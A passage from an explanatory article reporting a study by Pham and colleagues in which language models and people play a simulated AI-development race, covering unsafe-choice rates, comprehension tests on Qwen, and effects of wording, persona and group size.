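| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of these five models shows the predicted collapse between 60 and 90 per cent. The three Gemini models respond to risk gradually, while the two GPT models hardly respond. GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same average as people, but Pham and colleagues found that its sequences of choices were quite different from theirs.

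The other two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which made unsafe choices 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. If the three risk levels had equal numbers of races, its average implies that it was also nearly always safe at the middle level, 60 per cent. It would then have switched to safe choices where mutual safety becomes the better outcome, rather than where safety becomes risk-dominant. This policy is sensible when the opponent will make the same choice, as a copy of the same model often will. Races between different models would show whether it also works against less similar opponents.

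People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into 11 common patterns and found people in all of them. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Opus 5's. This matters for simulating imitation with language models, because players who all behave alike have no different behaviour to copy.

### Did the models understand the game?

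A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues checked for this with 685 test answers, but only from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
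| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen knew the rules but could not reliably apply them over several rounds. The larger models may have done much better, so Qwen's scores do not show that those models misunderstood the game. The larger models' choices alone also do not show whether they were weighing the risk of a setback or following a simpler habit.

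Changes in presentation also affected Qwen's play. When Pham and colleagues gave it a card with the correct payoffs, progress and risk for each combination of moves, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. When P meant safe, the rate of unsafe play depended on the story and differed by up to 34 percentage points from the rate with no story, but when Q meant safe, the stories made no difference. Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices are evidence about its sensitivity to wording, not its strategy.

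Instructions about character had even larger effects on the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Describing a company's chief executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A simulated race can therefore produce almost any level of safety, depending on how the researcher describes the players. Among people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

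Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The theory predicts that safety becomes harder to sustain as rivals are added, but neither model tested became steadily less safe. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. These results are weak evidence for or against the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs and instructions changed along with the number of players.
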